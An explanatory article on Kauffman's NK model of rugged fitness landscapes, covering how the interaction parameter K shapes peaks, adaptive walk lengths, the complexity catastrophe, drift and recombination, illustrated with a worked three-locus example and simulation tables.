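# Kauffman's NK fitness landscapes and the limits of adaptive improvement

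## What is the NK model and what does K measure?

The NK model is a mathematical model of adaptation by small steps. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed it with several colleagues in the late 1980s to study how far selection can improve something whose parts depend on one another. The model represents an organism, a protein or a design as a string of N parts and gives every possible string a number, its fitness. K is the number of other parts that affect each part's contribution to fitness. The parts contribute independently when K is 0, and each part's contribution depends on the entire string when K is at its maximum, N − 1. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, trace the model's spread from evolutionary biology into evolutionary computation, management science and economics.

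In biology, fitness is roughly reproductive success, and a genotype is an organism's set of gene variants. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype or design and defines which ones are a single change apart. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, points out that a new way of producing variants in effect makes a new landscape, even if every fitness value stays the same. For example, a genotype or design that no single change can improve may be easy to improve once two parts can change together.

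### From Wright's picture to a tunable model

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape idea in a 1932 paper. According to Pigliucci (2008), *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, he used pictures because his mentor, E. M. East, feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. Geneticists of the time guessed that higher organisms had a thousand genes or more. With a modest number of variants of each gene, the possible combinations outnumber the particles in the universe, so any real population occupies a minute part of that space. Wright's first figure showed small versions of this space as solids with a gene combination at each corner. The most complex had 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. He admitted that a true picture would need about 9,000 dimensions. His second figure reduced the space to a flat contour map with peaks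 and valleys.

Wright expected selection to carry a species to the nearest peak and leave it there, even if there were higher peaks across the valleys. He saw the central problem of evolution as explaining how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one. He proposed that a species splits into small local populations, some of which drift off their peak by chance and come within reach of another. Pigliucci objects that genotypes can't be arranged on a plane with each one beside its real neighbours, so the contour lines have no clear meaning. He also doubts that being stuck on a lower peak is much of a problem for a species that is already good enough to survive. His first objection does not apply to the NK model, which uses the corners and edges of Wright's first figure rather than a plane.

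In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (1987), Kauffman and the ecologist Simon Levin treated adaptation as a walk along those edges, with each step leading to a fitter neighbour. They worked out the theory in most detail for the uncorrelated landscape, where every string's fitness is an independent random draw. The mathematician John Kingman had earlier used a similar scheme and named it the House of Cards, because a single mutation brings down everything that evolution has built.

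Kauffman and Levin thought most real landscapes were correlated, meaning that a genotype and its neighbours tend to have similar fitness. They tried to model this simply by confining each genotype's fitness rank to a band around the ranks of its neighbours. In this model, the supply of improvements stays constant almost to the top. But when they simulated two problems with correlated landscapes (evolving a network of genes towards a target pattern, and shortening a travelling salesman's route), improvements came quickly at first and then became scarce. The band model was wrong for both problems, and they conceded that no universal theory of correlated landscapes was in sight.

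Kauffman and colleagues introduced the NK model, a family of correlated fitness landscapes, in 1988. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) set it out in the form that later reviews cite. Raising K changes the landscape from one with a single smooth peak to a completely random one. Their immediate purpose was to describe how antibodies improve, mutation by mutation, as the body fights an infection.

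### The definition

Each variable position in the string is a locus (plural loci), and in the simplest version a locus has two possible states, 0 and 1. There are then 2^N strings. Each has N neighbours, one for every locus that could flip. The fitness of a string x is

F(x) = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ(xᵢ and the states of its K partners),

where the sum runs over all N loci and fᵢ is the contribution of locus i.

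Each locus in an NK landscape has K partners and a table with one row for every combination of its own state and its partners' states, which makes 2^(K+1) rows. Each row holds a random number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The fitness of a string is the average of the numbers in the rows that match it, one from each locus's table. A table has two rows when K = 0, eight when K = 2, and 2,048 when K = 10.

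F is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1, and a randomly chosen string scores about 0.5. The fitness of the reachable peaks falls towards this same level when K grows along with N, an effect that Kauffman named the complexity catastrophe. Each choice of N and K defines a huge collection of landscapes, one for each way the random numbers might fall, and most results about the model are averages over that collection. Notation varies in the literature. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, write L for the number of loci and k for K + 1.

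Kauffman and Weinberger justify using random numbers by arguing that the joint effects of many interacting parts are too intricate to work out one by one, and that random values may capture their statistics well enough. Physicists had taken the same approach to spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials in which the surrounding atoms pull each atom's magnetic direction in conflicting ways. The NK model is mathematically closely related to their models.

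Kauffman used two rules for choosing the partners of each locus. With adjacent partners, each locus depends on its K nearest neighbours along the string, half on either side, and the string closes into a ring so that the loci at the ends also have neighbours on both sides. With random partners, each locus depends on K others chosen at random. Kauffman and Weinberger judged that the choice made little difference to the basic structure of the landscape, though in their simulations with 96 loci and K = 8, a climb took 28 steps on average with adjacent partners and 35 with random ones.

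### Adaptive walks and peaks

An adaptive walk is a series of single changes to a string, each of which raises its fitness. The walk ends when it reaches a local peak, a string fitter than all those one change away. The global peak is the fittest string of all. A walk can end there, but the procedure does not specifically search for it, because each step compares the current string only with its immediate neighbours.

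When several neighbours are fitter, a random adaptive walk moves to any of them with equal probability, while a greedy walk always moves to the fittest. Kauffman and Weinberger mostly used random walks, which they justified with an argument from the population geneticist John Gillespie. If useful mutations are rare and selection is strong, nearly all members of a population share one genotype for long periods. When a fitter mutant appears, its descendants replace the rest, so the whole population moves like a single point.

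### An example with three loci

Kauffman and Weinberger illustrate the definition with N = 3 and K = 2, so every locus depends on both others. K = 1 is more instructive because changing one locus leaves one of the three contributions unchanged. In this example, the loci form a ring in which locus 1 depends on locus 2, locus 2 on locus 3, and locus 3 on locus 1. The random draws might come out like this:

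| Inputs | f₁(x₁, x₂) | f₂(x₂, x₃) | f₃(x₃, x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the string 110, loci 1 and 2 are both 1, so f₁ is 0.9. Locus 2 is 1 and locus 3 is 0, so f₂ is 0.4. The third table takes locus 3 before locus 1, so its inputs are 01 and f₃ is 0.3. The string's fitness is the average of these three values, 0.533. The same procedure gives the fitness of the other seven strings.

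| String | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 | none |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 000, 011, 101 |
| 010 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.367 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.433 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 101 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.467 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.867 | none |

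The landscape has two peaks, 000 with fitness 0.600 and 111 with fitness 0.867. A walk that starts from 100 can end at either, because all three of its neighbours are fitter. A step to 000 ends the walk on the lower peak, since every single change from there lowers fitness, to 0.433 at best. A step to 101 or 110 leads to 111. A random adaptive walk from 100 therefore has two chances in three of reaching the global peak. A greedy walk from 100 always ends at 000, because that step gives the largest immediate gain.

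At 111 each table happens to give its highest entry, so the best string involves no compromise. The only difficulty is reaching it. With more loci and more partners this becomes rare, and a state that gives a high entry in one locus's table will usually lower the entry in another's. Altenberg calls these conflicting constraints.

### Kinds of epistasis

The second peak exists because of epistasis, the dependence of a change's effect on the state of other loci. Flipping locus 1 in the string 000 lowers fitness by 0.167, but flipping it in 010, which differs only at locus 2, raises fitness by 0.200. Epistasis that turns a helpful change into a harmful one, or the reverse, is called sign epistasis. The effect of flipping locus 2 also depends on locus 1: it lowers fitness by 0.267 when locus 1 is 0 and raises it by 0.100 when locus 1 is 1. Because each change reverses the sign of the other's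 effect, this is reciprocal sign epistasis. Making both changes turns 000 into 110, which is still less fit than 000, but flipping locus 3 then raises fitness and produces 111.

When locus 3 is set to 1, flipping locus 1 raises fitness by 0.133 if locus 2 is 0 and by 0.500 if locus 2 is 1. The effect changes in size but not in sign, which biologists call magnitude epistasis, and it does not obstruct an adaptive walk. The interaction between loci 1 and 2 is equally strong whether locus 3 is 0 or 1, since flipping locus 2 raises the value of flipping locus 1 by 0.367 in both cases. Whether that is enough to reverse the sign depends on what flipping locus 1 does to the rest of the string, which K does not measure because it only counts interactions.

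*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical proofs linking epistasis to peaks. If no change is exactly neutral, a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis, with at least n − 1 instances for n peaks. But a landscape with many loci can have a single peak even when almost every pair of loci shows reciprocal sign epistasis, whatever the state of the others. So K above 0 makes several peaks possible but does not guarantee them.

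### Why K tunes ruggedness

Ruggedness covers two properties of a landscape: how many local peaks it has, and how poorly fitness at one point predicts fitness nearby. K acts on the second in a way that is easy to calculate. When one locus flips, the inputs change in its own table and in the table of every locus that has it as a partner. On average that makes K + 1 tables out of N. Each of those tables now gives a different entry, drawn independently of the old one, while the remaining N − K − 1 contributions stay exactly as they were. The correlation between the fitnesses of neighbouring strings is simply the share of contributions that survive the change:

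correlation = 1 − (K + 1)/N.

If the correlation were 1, a string's fitness would be enough to predict its neighbour's exactly, and at 0 it is no help. With 96 loci, the correlation is 0.99 at K = 0, 0.97 at K = 2, 0.91 at K = 8 and 0.49 at K = 48. It reaches 0 at K = 95, where the landscape is the House of Cards. In the example with three loci and K = 1, it is one third, because each flip redraws two of the three contributions.

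Hwang and colleagues give the formula for the correlation in fitness between two strings that differ at d loci. It is the chance that d randomly chosen loci all miss the K + 1 loci on which a given contribution depends. With 96 loci, ten changes leave a correlation of 0.72 if K = 2 but only 0.35 if K = 8. A searcher who moves ten steps away from a good string on the K = 2 landscape is therefore still likely to be at a string of above-average fitness.

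K determines how long an improvement found during a climb stays useful. At K = 0, the better state of a locus is better in every string, so improvements add up in any order and the only peak is the string with every locus in its better state. At K = N − 1, each accepted change redraws every contribution, including those that earlier changes had improved, so what helped before doesn't predict what will help next. At values in between, a change redraws K + 1 contributions, including that of the changed locus, but keeps most of the earlier gains. On simulated landscapes of 16 loci, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2 and 184 at K = 4.

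However, a landscape can be smooth, in the sense that nearby designs perform alike, and still have many peaks. In the same simulations, with K fixed at 2, going from 8 to 16 loci raised the number of peaks from 5 to 26 and the correlation between neighbours from 0.63 to 0.81. Adding loci at a fixed K means that each single step changes fitness less, but it also creates more peaks where a walk can stop.

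Ruggedness also depends on which loci interact, not only on N and K. The correlation formula holds for every scheme in which each locus has its own contribution and exactly K partners, but Hwang and colleagues show that the number of peaks and the routes up to them depend on which loci are partners. In one of their schemes, the star, a few central loci affect every contribution and each of the others affects only one. In a ring, all loci have equal influence, yet K and the correlation are the same as in the star. K is the number of other loci that affect each contribution. The number of contributions that each locus affects averages K + 1, but it can vary widely between loci, as it does in the star.

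K is also hard to observe directly in real organisms. Kauffman and Weinberger estimated it for antibodies from the number of mutations through which maturing antibodies improve, which is about six to eight. The model produces walks that short when K is about 40, which would mean that each amino acid's contribution depends on about 40 others. They treat K as a constant, though they say it presumably varies from site to site. Their estimate is based on matching this one fact about antibodies, and it assumes that the antibody landscape is of the NK type.

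### What the model leaves out

N is fixed in the NK model, so a genome cannot gain genes, a machine cannot gain components, and the set of possible strings never changes. Altenberg describes an extension of Kauffman's model in which a genome grows by accepting new genes that raise fitness.

The fitness tables are also fixed. Kauffman and Levin acknowledged the limitation of fixed landscapes in 1987, before the NK model existed. They noted that environments change, and that a genotype's fitness may depend on how common it is in the population or on what other species are doing. On a real landscape, a peak may therefore become lower after a population reaches it.

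The interactions are random, with no pattern in the table entries. The parts of a real organism or machine interact for physical and functional reasons, and engineers often choose which parts will touch. Hwang and colleagues regard the partner scheme as a crude stand-in for this kind of architecture. The continuous random draws are another simplification. They practically never produce a tie, so every change in the model either helps or harms, whereas many real mutations do neither. An adaptive walk also reduces a population to one point that only moves uphill. This leaves out sexual recombination and the chance drift that Wright relied on to get a species across a valley.

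### Three senses of open-ended improvement

Whether improvement on a landscape can be open-ended depends on what the phrase means, and it has at least three senses.

Fitness in the NK model has an upper bound for every value of K. It is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1, and no search can find a fitness higher than that of the fittest of the 2^N possible strings. This bound follows from how the model defines fitness, so it is not evidence about whether organisms or technologies face a ceiling.

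Open-endedness can also mean that gains do not stop within the time considered. This is compatible with a ceiling, because a process that always covers half the remaining distance to its limit improves forever without passing it. On an NK landscape gains must stop eventually, because a walk that only goes up cannot visit the same string twice and so has at most 2^N − 1 steps. For 100 loci that is about 10^30 steps, too many to matter in practice, so short walks stop for other reasons. Srivastava and colleagues also discuss landscapes, some with only a single peak, on which reaching a peak may take longer than is feasible. Open-endedness in this sense depends on the time allowed, so a landscape can be open-ended over a million generations but not over a billion.

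In a third sense, improvement is open-ended if new kinds of parts and functions keep appearing, as when an animal lineage acquires eyes or an engineer adds a radio to a car. No NK landscape allows this, whatever the value of K, because the loci and their possible states are fixed. Novelty of this kind is also separate from rising fitness, since a lineage could keep acquiring new parts for a very long time without becoming fitter, or improve steadily by adjusting the parts it already has.

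## Why do adaptive walks stop early when K is high?

The length of an adaptive walk depends on how common local peaks are and how soon the walk reaches one. Both are easiest to calculate on the uncorrelated landscape, where K = N − 1 and each genotype's fitness is an independent random draw.

### How many peaks there are

A string and its N neighbours make a group of N + 1. On an uncorrelated landscape, each member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that a random string is a local peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N strings, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). With 20 loci, that is 1,048,576/21, or about 49,932. The variance formula in Pahujani and Krug (2025), *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, implies a standard deviation of only about 150 peaks, so the number varies little from one such landscape to another.

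Pahujani and Krug use these two expressions to settle an old disagreement between Wright and the statistician Ronald Fisher. Wright expected real landscapes to have many peaks. Fisher argued that with many dimensions almost every point would have a fitter neighbour, because a peak must be fitter than all its neighbours. On an uncorrelated landscape both were right. Going from 20 loci to 40 roughly halves the share of strings that are peaks, from 1 in 21 to 1 in 41, but raises the number of peaks from about 50,000 to about 27 billion.

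A single walk can reach very few of the local peaks. Kauffman and Levin estimated an upper limit on how many by multiplying the number of choices at each step. With 64 loci, a walk from the worst string has 64 fitter neighbours to choose from, then about 32, then 16, and so on down to one. This gives at most about two million routes, on a landscape with about 2.8 × 10^17 peaks.

### Why the number of choices halves

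Suppose a walk has reached a string that is fitter than 80% of all strings. Its neighbours are independent draws, so about 20% of them are fitter still. The walk moves to one of these at random, which on average lies halfway between the current string and the top of the ranking, so only about 10% of the new string's neighbours are fitter. With 100 loci, a walk that starts from a string of median fitness has about 50 fitter neighbours at first, then 25, 12, 6 and 3 after successive steps. Once the expected number drops below one, the walk will probably stop.

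Repeatedly halving the gap to the top gives Kauffman and Levin's upper bound of log₂(N − 1) steps for a walk from the worst string, or 6.6 steps with 100 loci. The true average is lower because the jumps are unequal, and a jump that closes nine tenths of the gap saves more steps than a jump that closes one tenth adds. On a logarithmic scale, the average step divides the gap by e (about 2.72) rather than 2, so the length grows as the natural logarithm of N. *Properties of Random Fitness Landscapes and Their Influence on Evolutionary Dynamics* (Nowak, 2015) derives an average of ln N + 0.1 steps for a walk from a random string. That is 4.7 steps with 100 loci and 7.0 with 1,000, so ten times as many loci add little more than two steps.

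Each step also takes longer to find than the last. When half of all strings are fitter than the current one, a searcher who tries changes at random needs two tries on average to find an improvement. When a quarter are fitter, it needs four. Each improvement roughly halves the share of fitter strings, so the wait roughly doubles. Kauffman and Levin derived this rule for long jumps, which change so many loci at once that the new string's fitness is unrelated to the old one's. A search by long jumps practically never runs out of strings to try, but ten improvements take about a thousand tries and twenty take about a million. Their simulations of gene networks with 50 and 100 genes closely matched the rule. For a travelling salesman's route through 100 cities, improvements also accumulated with the logarithm of time, at about 0.8 of the predicted rate.

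When a walk makes single changes, the waits for an improvement lengthen in the same way, but only until there are no neighbours left to try. Drossel reports in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* that the time to reach a peak on an uncorrelated landscape is proportional to N.

### Random, greedy and reluctant walks

The rule for choosing the next step affects the length of the walk much more than its end point. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, compared random and greedy walks with reluctant walks, which take the smallest available improvement. The table shows the averages for an uncorrelated landscape, using Nowak's slightly more exact length for the random walk.

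| Rule | Average steps | Steps with 100 loci | Share of strings fitter than the end point, 100 loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | e − 1 | 1.7 | 0.40% |
| Random | ln N + 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.62% |
| Reluctant | N/2 | 50 | 1.0% |

The average length of a greedy walk does not depend on N once N is large. The walk lasts at least n steps only if the best strings in the first n neighbourhoods come in rising order of fitness. For n independent draws, the chance of that is 1/n!, so the average length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … = e − 1, or about 1.72 steps. The walk stops so early because the first step reaches the best of N random strings, and the next neighbourhood often contains nothing better.

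A reluctant walk always takes the smallest available improvement in fitness. The N neighbours of each string divide the fitness ranking into intervals of about 1/N, and each step climbs one interval, so a walk from the middle takes about N/2 steps. It ends at the rank of an average local peak, while greedy and random walks tend to end on higher ones. It must also test every neighbour at each step to find the smallest improvement. With 100 loci, it tests about 5,000 strings, while a greedy walk tests about 270.

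Nowak and Krug simulated adaptive walks on correlated landscapes with 256 loci and randomly chosen partners. For some values of K, reluctant walks reached the highest fitness and greedy walks the lowest. Those reluctant walks could take several times as many steps as there were loci, so the average locus flipped more than once.

The effect of K on walk length is clearest in a version of the model that divides the string into separate blocks of K + 1 loci. Each block is a small uncorrelated landscape, and the total walk length is the sum of the lengths within the blocks. A random walk therefore takes about N/(K + 1) × ln(K + 1) steps. With 96 loci, that is 25 steps when K = 7, 8 steps when K = 47 and fewer than 5 when K = 95. Walks are longer when each locus has adjacent or random partners instead of being grouped in blocks, but in Nowak and Krug's simulations greedy and random walks still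 shortened as K rose.

### The complexity catastrophe

When N and K are both large, nearly all strings have almost the same fitness, so a walk can end among the top 1% of strings and still reach only a mediocre fitness.

This happens because fitness is the average of N independent contributions, in which high and low values largely cancel. Each contribution has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so their average has the same mean but a variance of 1/(12N). With 20 loci, about one string in 16 has a fitness above 0.6. With 100 loci it is about one in 3,700, and with 1,000 loci it is fewer than one in 10^27.

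As the number of loci (N) grows, high-fitness strings become rare much faster than the number of neighbours increases. On an uncorrelated landscape with 20 loci, a string with fitness 0.6 has on average about one fitter neighbour. With 100 loci the average is only 0.03, so most walks will have stopped before reaching that level. Drossel gives the height of a typical peak as about 0.5 + √(ln(N + 1)/(6N)), an approximation for large N that is slightly too high for small N.

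| Loci (K = N − 1) | Standard deviation of fitness | Typical peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.51 |

The single peak at K = 0 has an average fitness of about 0.67 for any N, because the better of two uniform draws averages two thirds. Average peak fitness also declines towards 0.5 when K and N grow in proportion.

The catastrophe occurs because walks fail to reach good strings, even though high peaks still exist on these landscapes. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) bounds the height of the global peak by finding a level that fewer than one of the 2^N strings would be expected to exceed. For uniform contributions on an uncorrelated landscape, that level is about 0.81 however large N becomes. A typical local peak is therefore little more than a quarter of the way from the average string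 to the best one when there are 100 loci, and about a tenth of the way when there are 1,000.

Kauffman and Levin tested the effect on their simulated gene networks. Fitness was how closely a network matched a target pattern, and an unselected network scored about 0.5. After 100 generations of long jumps, average fitness was 0.88 with 20 genes, 0.77 with 50 and 0.67 with 100. These networks are not NK landscapes, so the effect is not limited to Kauffman's random tables. But a long-jump search cannot get stuck on local peaks, so the figures measure how far it got in a fixed time.

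Bull (2021), in *On Sexual Selection*, repeated Kauffman's hill-climbing simulations on NK landscapes with 20 and 100 loci and K from 0 to 15. Each result was the average of 100 climbs of 20,000 generations. As K increased, fitness rose at first and then fell. For K above 6, climbs with 20 loci ended at significantly lower fitness than climbs with 100 loci, so the effect of K depends partly on how large it is relative to N, the number of loci.

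### Does the catastrophe depend on the choice of scale?

An obvious objection is that the decline comes from how the model measures fitness, since dividing by N is a convention. If fitness is the sum of the contributions instead of their average, a typical peak on an uncorrelated landscape is about 9 units above the mean with 100 loci and about 34 with 1,000. On that scale, selection achieves more as organisms become more complex.

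The model also keeps every contribution between 0 and 1, whatever the value of K, but parts with more partners might well have larger effects. If the spread of the contributions grew in proportion to √(K + 1), it would cancel the narrowing of fitness values that averaging causes, and typical peaks on the uncorrelated landscape would rise slowly with N.

The distribution of fitness contributions also matters. Kauffman and Levin's argument requires the share of strings above any fixed level to fall faster than the number of neighbours grows, and they conceded that the result was "not universal". Uniform contributions meet this condition, but very uneven ones may not. If the chance that a contribution exceeds a large value x falls only as x^(−1.5), one huge contribution can lift the entire average. The chance that some neighbour has such a contribution increases with N, so the reachable peaks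 would rise.

These objections count against reading the catastrophe as a general law about complex organisms, but much of the analysis still holds. On an uncorrelated landscape, the number of peaks and the lengths of greedy, random and reluctant walks depend only on how the strings rank in fitness, so neither the units nor the distribution affects them. The shortfall relative to the global peak also doesn't change with the units, because rescaling multiplies the distance a walk covers and the distance available by the same factor, so a walk on 1,000 loci still covers only about a tenth of the available distance.

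The size of K also matters more than the number of parts. Durrett and Limic prove, for adjacent partners and a wide class of distributions, that if K stays fixed while N grows, the average fitness per locus at local peaks approaches a constant. They then use the block picture to argue heuristically that this constant exceeds the mean by an amount of order √(log(K + 1)/(K + 1)). This suggests that adding parts does not lower the peaks if each part keeps the same number of partners, but that peaks get lower if each new part also gives the existing ones more partners.

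### Double mutations and longer jumps

If one or two loci can change at once, a string has N(N + 1)/2 neighbours instead of N, and it must be fitter than all of them to be a peak. With 20 loci, this reduces the expected number of peaks on an uncorrelated landscape from 49,932 to about 4,970.

With 100 loci, allowing pairs of mutations as well as single ones raises the number of neighbours from 100 to 5,050, but the typical peak only from about 0.59 to 0.62. In general, allowing up to k changes at once multiplies a peak's height above the mean by roughly √k, while the number of strings to test grows roughly as N^k. For any fixed k, the peaks still fall towards 0.5 as N grows. A searcher who could predict which pairs work well together would not have to test them all, but mutations arise regardless of whether they work well together. If a particular mutation arises once in a million births,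 a particular pair arises together about once in a trillion.

Pairs of changes can help more on a correlated landscape. In Kauffman and Levin's simulations of the travelling salesman problem, a search that made one swap of two cities at a time stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three swaps at once were still finding improvements after 1,000 generations. Four swaps at once worked less well than three, and completely random rearrangements worked worse still. They argued that a search with large jumps finds a good hill but doesn't climb it, because most of its jumps land somewhere else.

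They expected a population with both small and large mutations to use each in turn. Large jumps bring the biggest gains early, and small steps then climb the nearest hill. Eventually the population has to wait for a rare jump that lands higher on another hill, and that wait more than doubles each time. Drossel considers large jumps the least accepted explanation of how species reach high peaks, since a large random change is very unlikely to be an improvement.

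### Drifting across a valley

Real populations sometimes move downhill. Less fit mutants are always present in small numbers, and one of their descendants may acquire a second mutation that makes it fitter than the original. The population can also drift off a peak by chance. According to Drossel, this happens easily when the peak's fitness advantage is no larger than about one divided by the population size. This threshold is 0.1% in a population of 1,000 and 0.0001% in a population of a million.

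Nowak simulated populations of 1,000 individuals with 16 loci on landscapes that combined a steady slope with random variation. Populations without recombination could escape the first local peak that trapped them, although this slowed adaptation considerably. Escapes within 2,500 generations became more common as the mutation rate rose and less common as the landscape became more rugged.

But a higher mutation rate also makes good peaks harder to keep. Drossel considers a simple case where one string is fitter than all the others, which are equally fit. The population stays gathered around the best string only if e^(−m) is greater than the fitness of the other strings divided by that of the best, where m is the average number of mutations per copy. If the best string is 10% fitter than the rest, m must stay below about 0.095, or roughly one mutation in every ten copies. Above that rate,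 the population wanders away from the peak, as it would from a higher peak with the same relative advantage.

Drift lowers fitness much less if the landscape has level ridges, where a population can move without becoming less fit. The standard NK model has no such ridges, so it may exaggerate how firmly a real population is stuck.

### Recombination

Recombination builds a new genotype from parts of two parents' genotypes. It can combine useful mutations that arose in different individuals, without waiting for one lineage to acquire them one after another. In Nowak's simulations, each locus came from either parent with equal probability. Recombining populations fell behind at first, then climbed faster than the others for a time if the landscape was not too rugged. Greater ruggedness shortened or removed this advantage. Once recombining populations reached a local peak, only a tiny fraction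 escaped, far fewer than without recombination.

Recombination makes valleys harder to cross because it breaks up the combinations of mutations needed to cross them. Suppose two mutations are harmful separately but helpful together, and one individual in a large population on a local peak carries both. Nearly all its mates carry neither, so under Nowak's scheme each of its offspring has a one-quarter chance of inheriting both. In a population of constant size, each individual has two offspring on average, so without a fitness advantage, the carrier would pass the pair to an average of half an offspring. While the pair is rare, it can spread only if it more than doubles fitness. Without recombination, any advantage gives it some chance of spreading.

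Bull obtained a more favourable result with simulated organisms that carried two genomes and recombined them. They reached higher fitness than the single-genome climbers whenever K was above 0. An organism's fitness was the average of its two genomes' fitness, which Bull argues in effect smooths the landscape. But a single organism represented the entire population and recombined only its own two genomes, so a rare useful combination never had to survive mating with a majority that lacked it. That was the main obstacle for recombining populations on Nowak's landscapes.

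## How far does a low-K landscape let a population climb?

At K = 0, every series of improvements leads to the single peak. A random starting string already has about half its loci in their better state, so a climb takes about N/2 steps. In simulations with 96 loci, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 48.8 steps.

Improvements also run out much more slowly than on an uncorrelated landscape, where the number of fitter neighbours halves at each step. At K = 0, that number falls by only one with each step. With 100 loci, a searcher who tries single changes at random needs about two tries to find the first improvement, 100 to find the last, and roughly 450 to find them all.

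The peak has an average fitness of 2/3, against 1/2 for a random string, so the whole climb gains only about 0.167, however many loci there are. With 100 loci, the climb takes about 50 steps of 1/300 each on average. With 1,000 loci, it takes about 500 steps of 1/3,000 each. The peak is the fittest string, so no change of any size can improve on it.

Low K therefore makes the highest peak reachable, but the fitness of that peak is limited whether K is low or high. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) notes that the expected sum of contributions at the global peak, divided by N, lies between two constants that do not depend on K. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) proves that if K grows in any fixed proportion to N, the highest fitness approaches the same limit as on an uncorrelated landscape. The number of nearly optimal strings also grows exponentially with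 N, though adaptive walks at high K stop long before reaching one.

### One partner per locus

One partner per locus is enough to give the landscape more than one peak. Suppose 100 loci form 50 separate pairs, and each locus's fitness contribution depends on its own state and its partner's, which makes this an NK landscape with K = 1.

Each pair has four possible states, and the fitness of each state is the average of two fresh random draws. The best of the four is always a peak within the pair. The state that differs from it at both loci is a second peak if it beats the other two, which happens one time in three, so a pair has 4/3 peaks on average. The pairs do not affect one another, so any combination of their peaks is a peak of the whole string. For 50 pairs, the expected number of peaks is (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million.

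A few landscapes with unusually many two-peaked pairs pull this average up. In a typical landscape, about 17 of the 50 pairs have two peaks, which gives 2^17, or about 131,000, peaks. The chance that a landscape has only one peak is (2/3)^50, less than two in a billion.

Yet the global peak is higher than at K = 0. It combines the best state of every pair. Each pair has four states, and each state's fitness is the average of two uniform draws. The best of the four has an expected fitness of about 0.712, compared with 0.667 at K = 0.

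Most walks do not reach the highest peak. In a two-peaked pair, each of the two states that are not peaks has both peaks as fitter neighbours. A random adaptive walk picks either with equal probability, so it ends on the lower one half the time. About one pair in six, or eight of the 50, gets stuck this way. The chance that all 50 pairs reach their best state is (5/6)^50, about one in 9,000. But a stuck pair still has the second-best of its four states, so the loss is small. A random adaptive walk ends at a fitness of about 0.687 on average, and a greedy walk at about 0.700. Both are higher than the only peak at K = 0, which every walk there reaches.

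### Why a little epistasis raises the climb

K has two opposing effects on how high a walk gets. Each extra partner doubles the number of rows in a locus's table, so there are more combinations to choose from and the best of them is better. But each choice also has to suit more loci at once, and the average of many contributions varies less than a single one.

In a landscape made of separate blocks of K + 1 loci, a typical peak within a block is the best of K + 2 draws, each the average of K + 1 random numbers. Its expected height rises from 0.667 at K = 0 to 0.675 at K = 1, then falls to about 0.65 at K = 8 and 0.63 at K = 16. Random and greedy walks tend to end somewhat higher than the typical peak.

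Kauffman and Weinberger found the same rise and fall in their simulations. The table gives their averages over 100 random adaptive walks with 96 loci.

| K | Final fitness, adjacent partners | Final fitness, random partners | Steps, adjacent | Steps, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | (same) | 48.8 | (same) |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 27.7 | 34.7 |
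| 16 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| 48 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 95 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Individual walks varied by about 0.02, so the advantage of K = 2 or K = 4 over K = 0 is well outside the sampling error. The advantage disappears by K = 16 with adjacent partners, but walks with random partners still end slightly higher at K = 16 than at K = 0.

At K = 2, the final fitness was 0.70 with 8 loci and 0.71 with 96, which fits Durrett and Limic's result for a fixed K. Kauffman and Weinberger took the similar fitness values as a hint about how to build complex systems.

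The rise at small K is weaker evidence that interactions are useful in themselves. It depends on the model's convention that every new row of a locus's fitness table is a fresh draw from the same distribution. A locus with one partner therefore gets four draws, while a locus with none gets two. If a locus had no partners but four possible states of its own, it would also get four draws, and the landscape's single peak would average 0.8, which is higher than any peak in the table. Every walk would reach it. The extra options therefore raise the peaks, and the interactions offset part of that gain.

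### How the arrangement of partners changes the number of peaks

The number of peaks also depends on which loci are partners, contrary to what Kauffman and Weinberger expected. Hwang and colleagues calculated how fast it grows with N for several arrangements, and found two classes. For large K, the share of strings that are peaks falls roughly as

exp(−βN × ln(K + 1)/(K + 1)),

where β is 1 for separate blocks and adjacent partners, and 2 for random partners. A smaller β means more peaks. The result for adjacent partners rests partly on a conjecture for some distributions of the contributions. β is also 2 for what they call the mean-field arrangement, in which every possible group of K + 1 loci has its own table and no locus or group is special.

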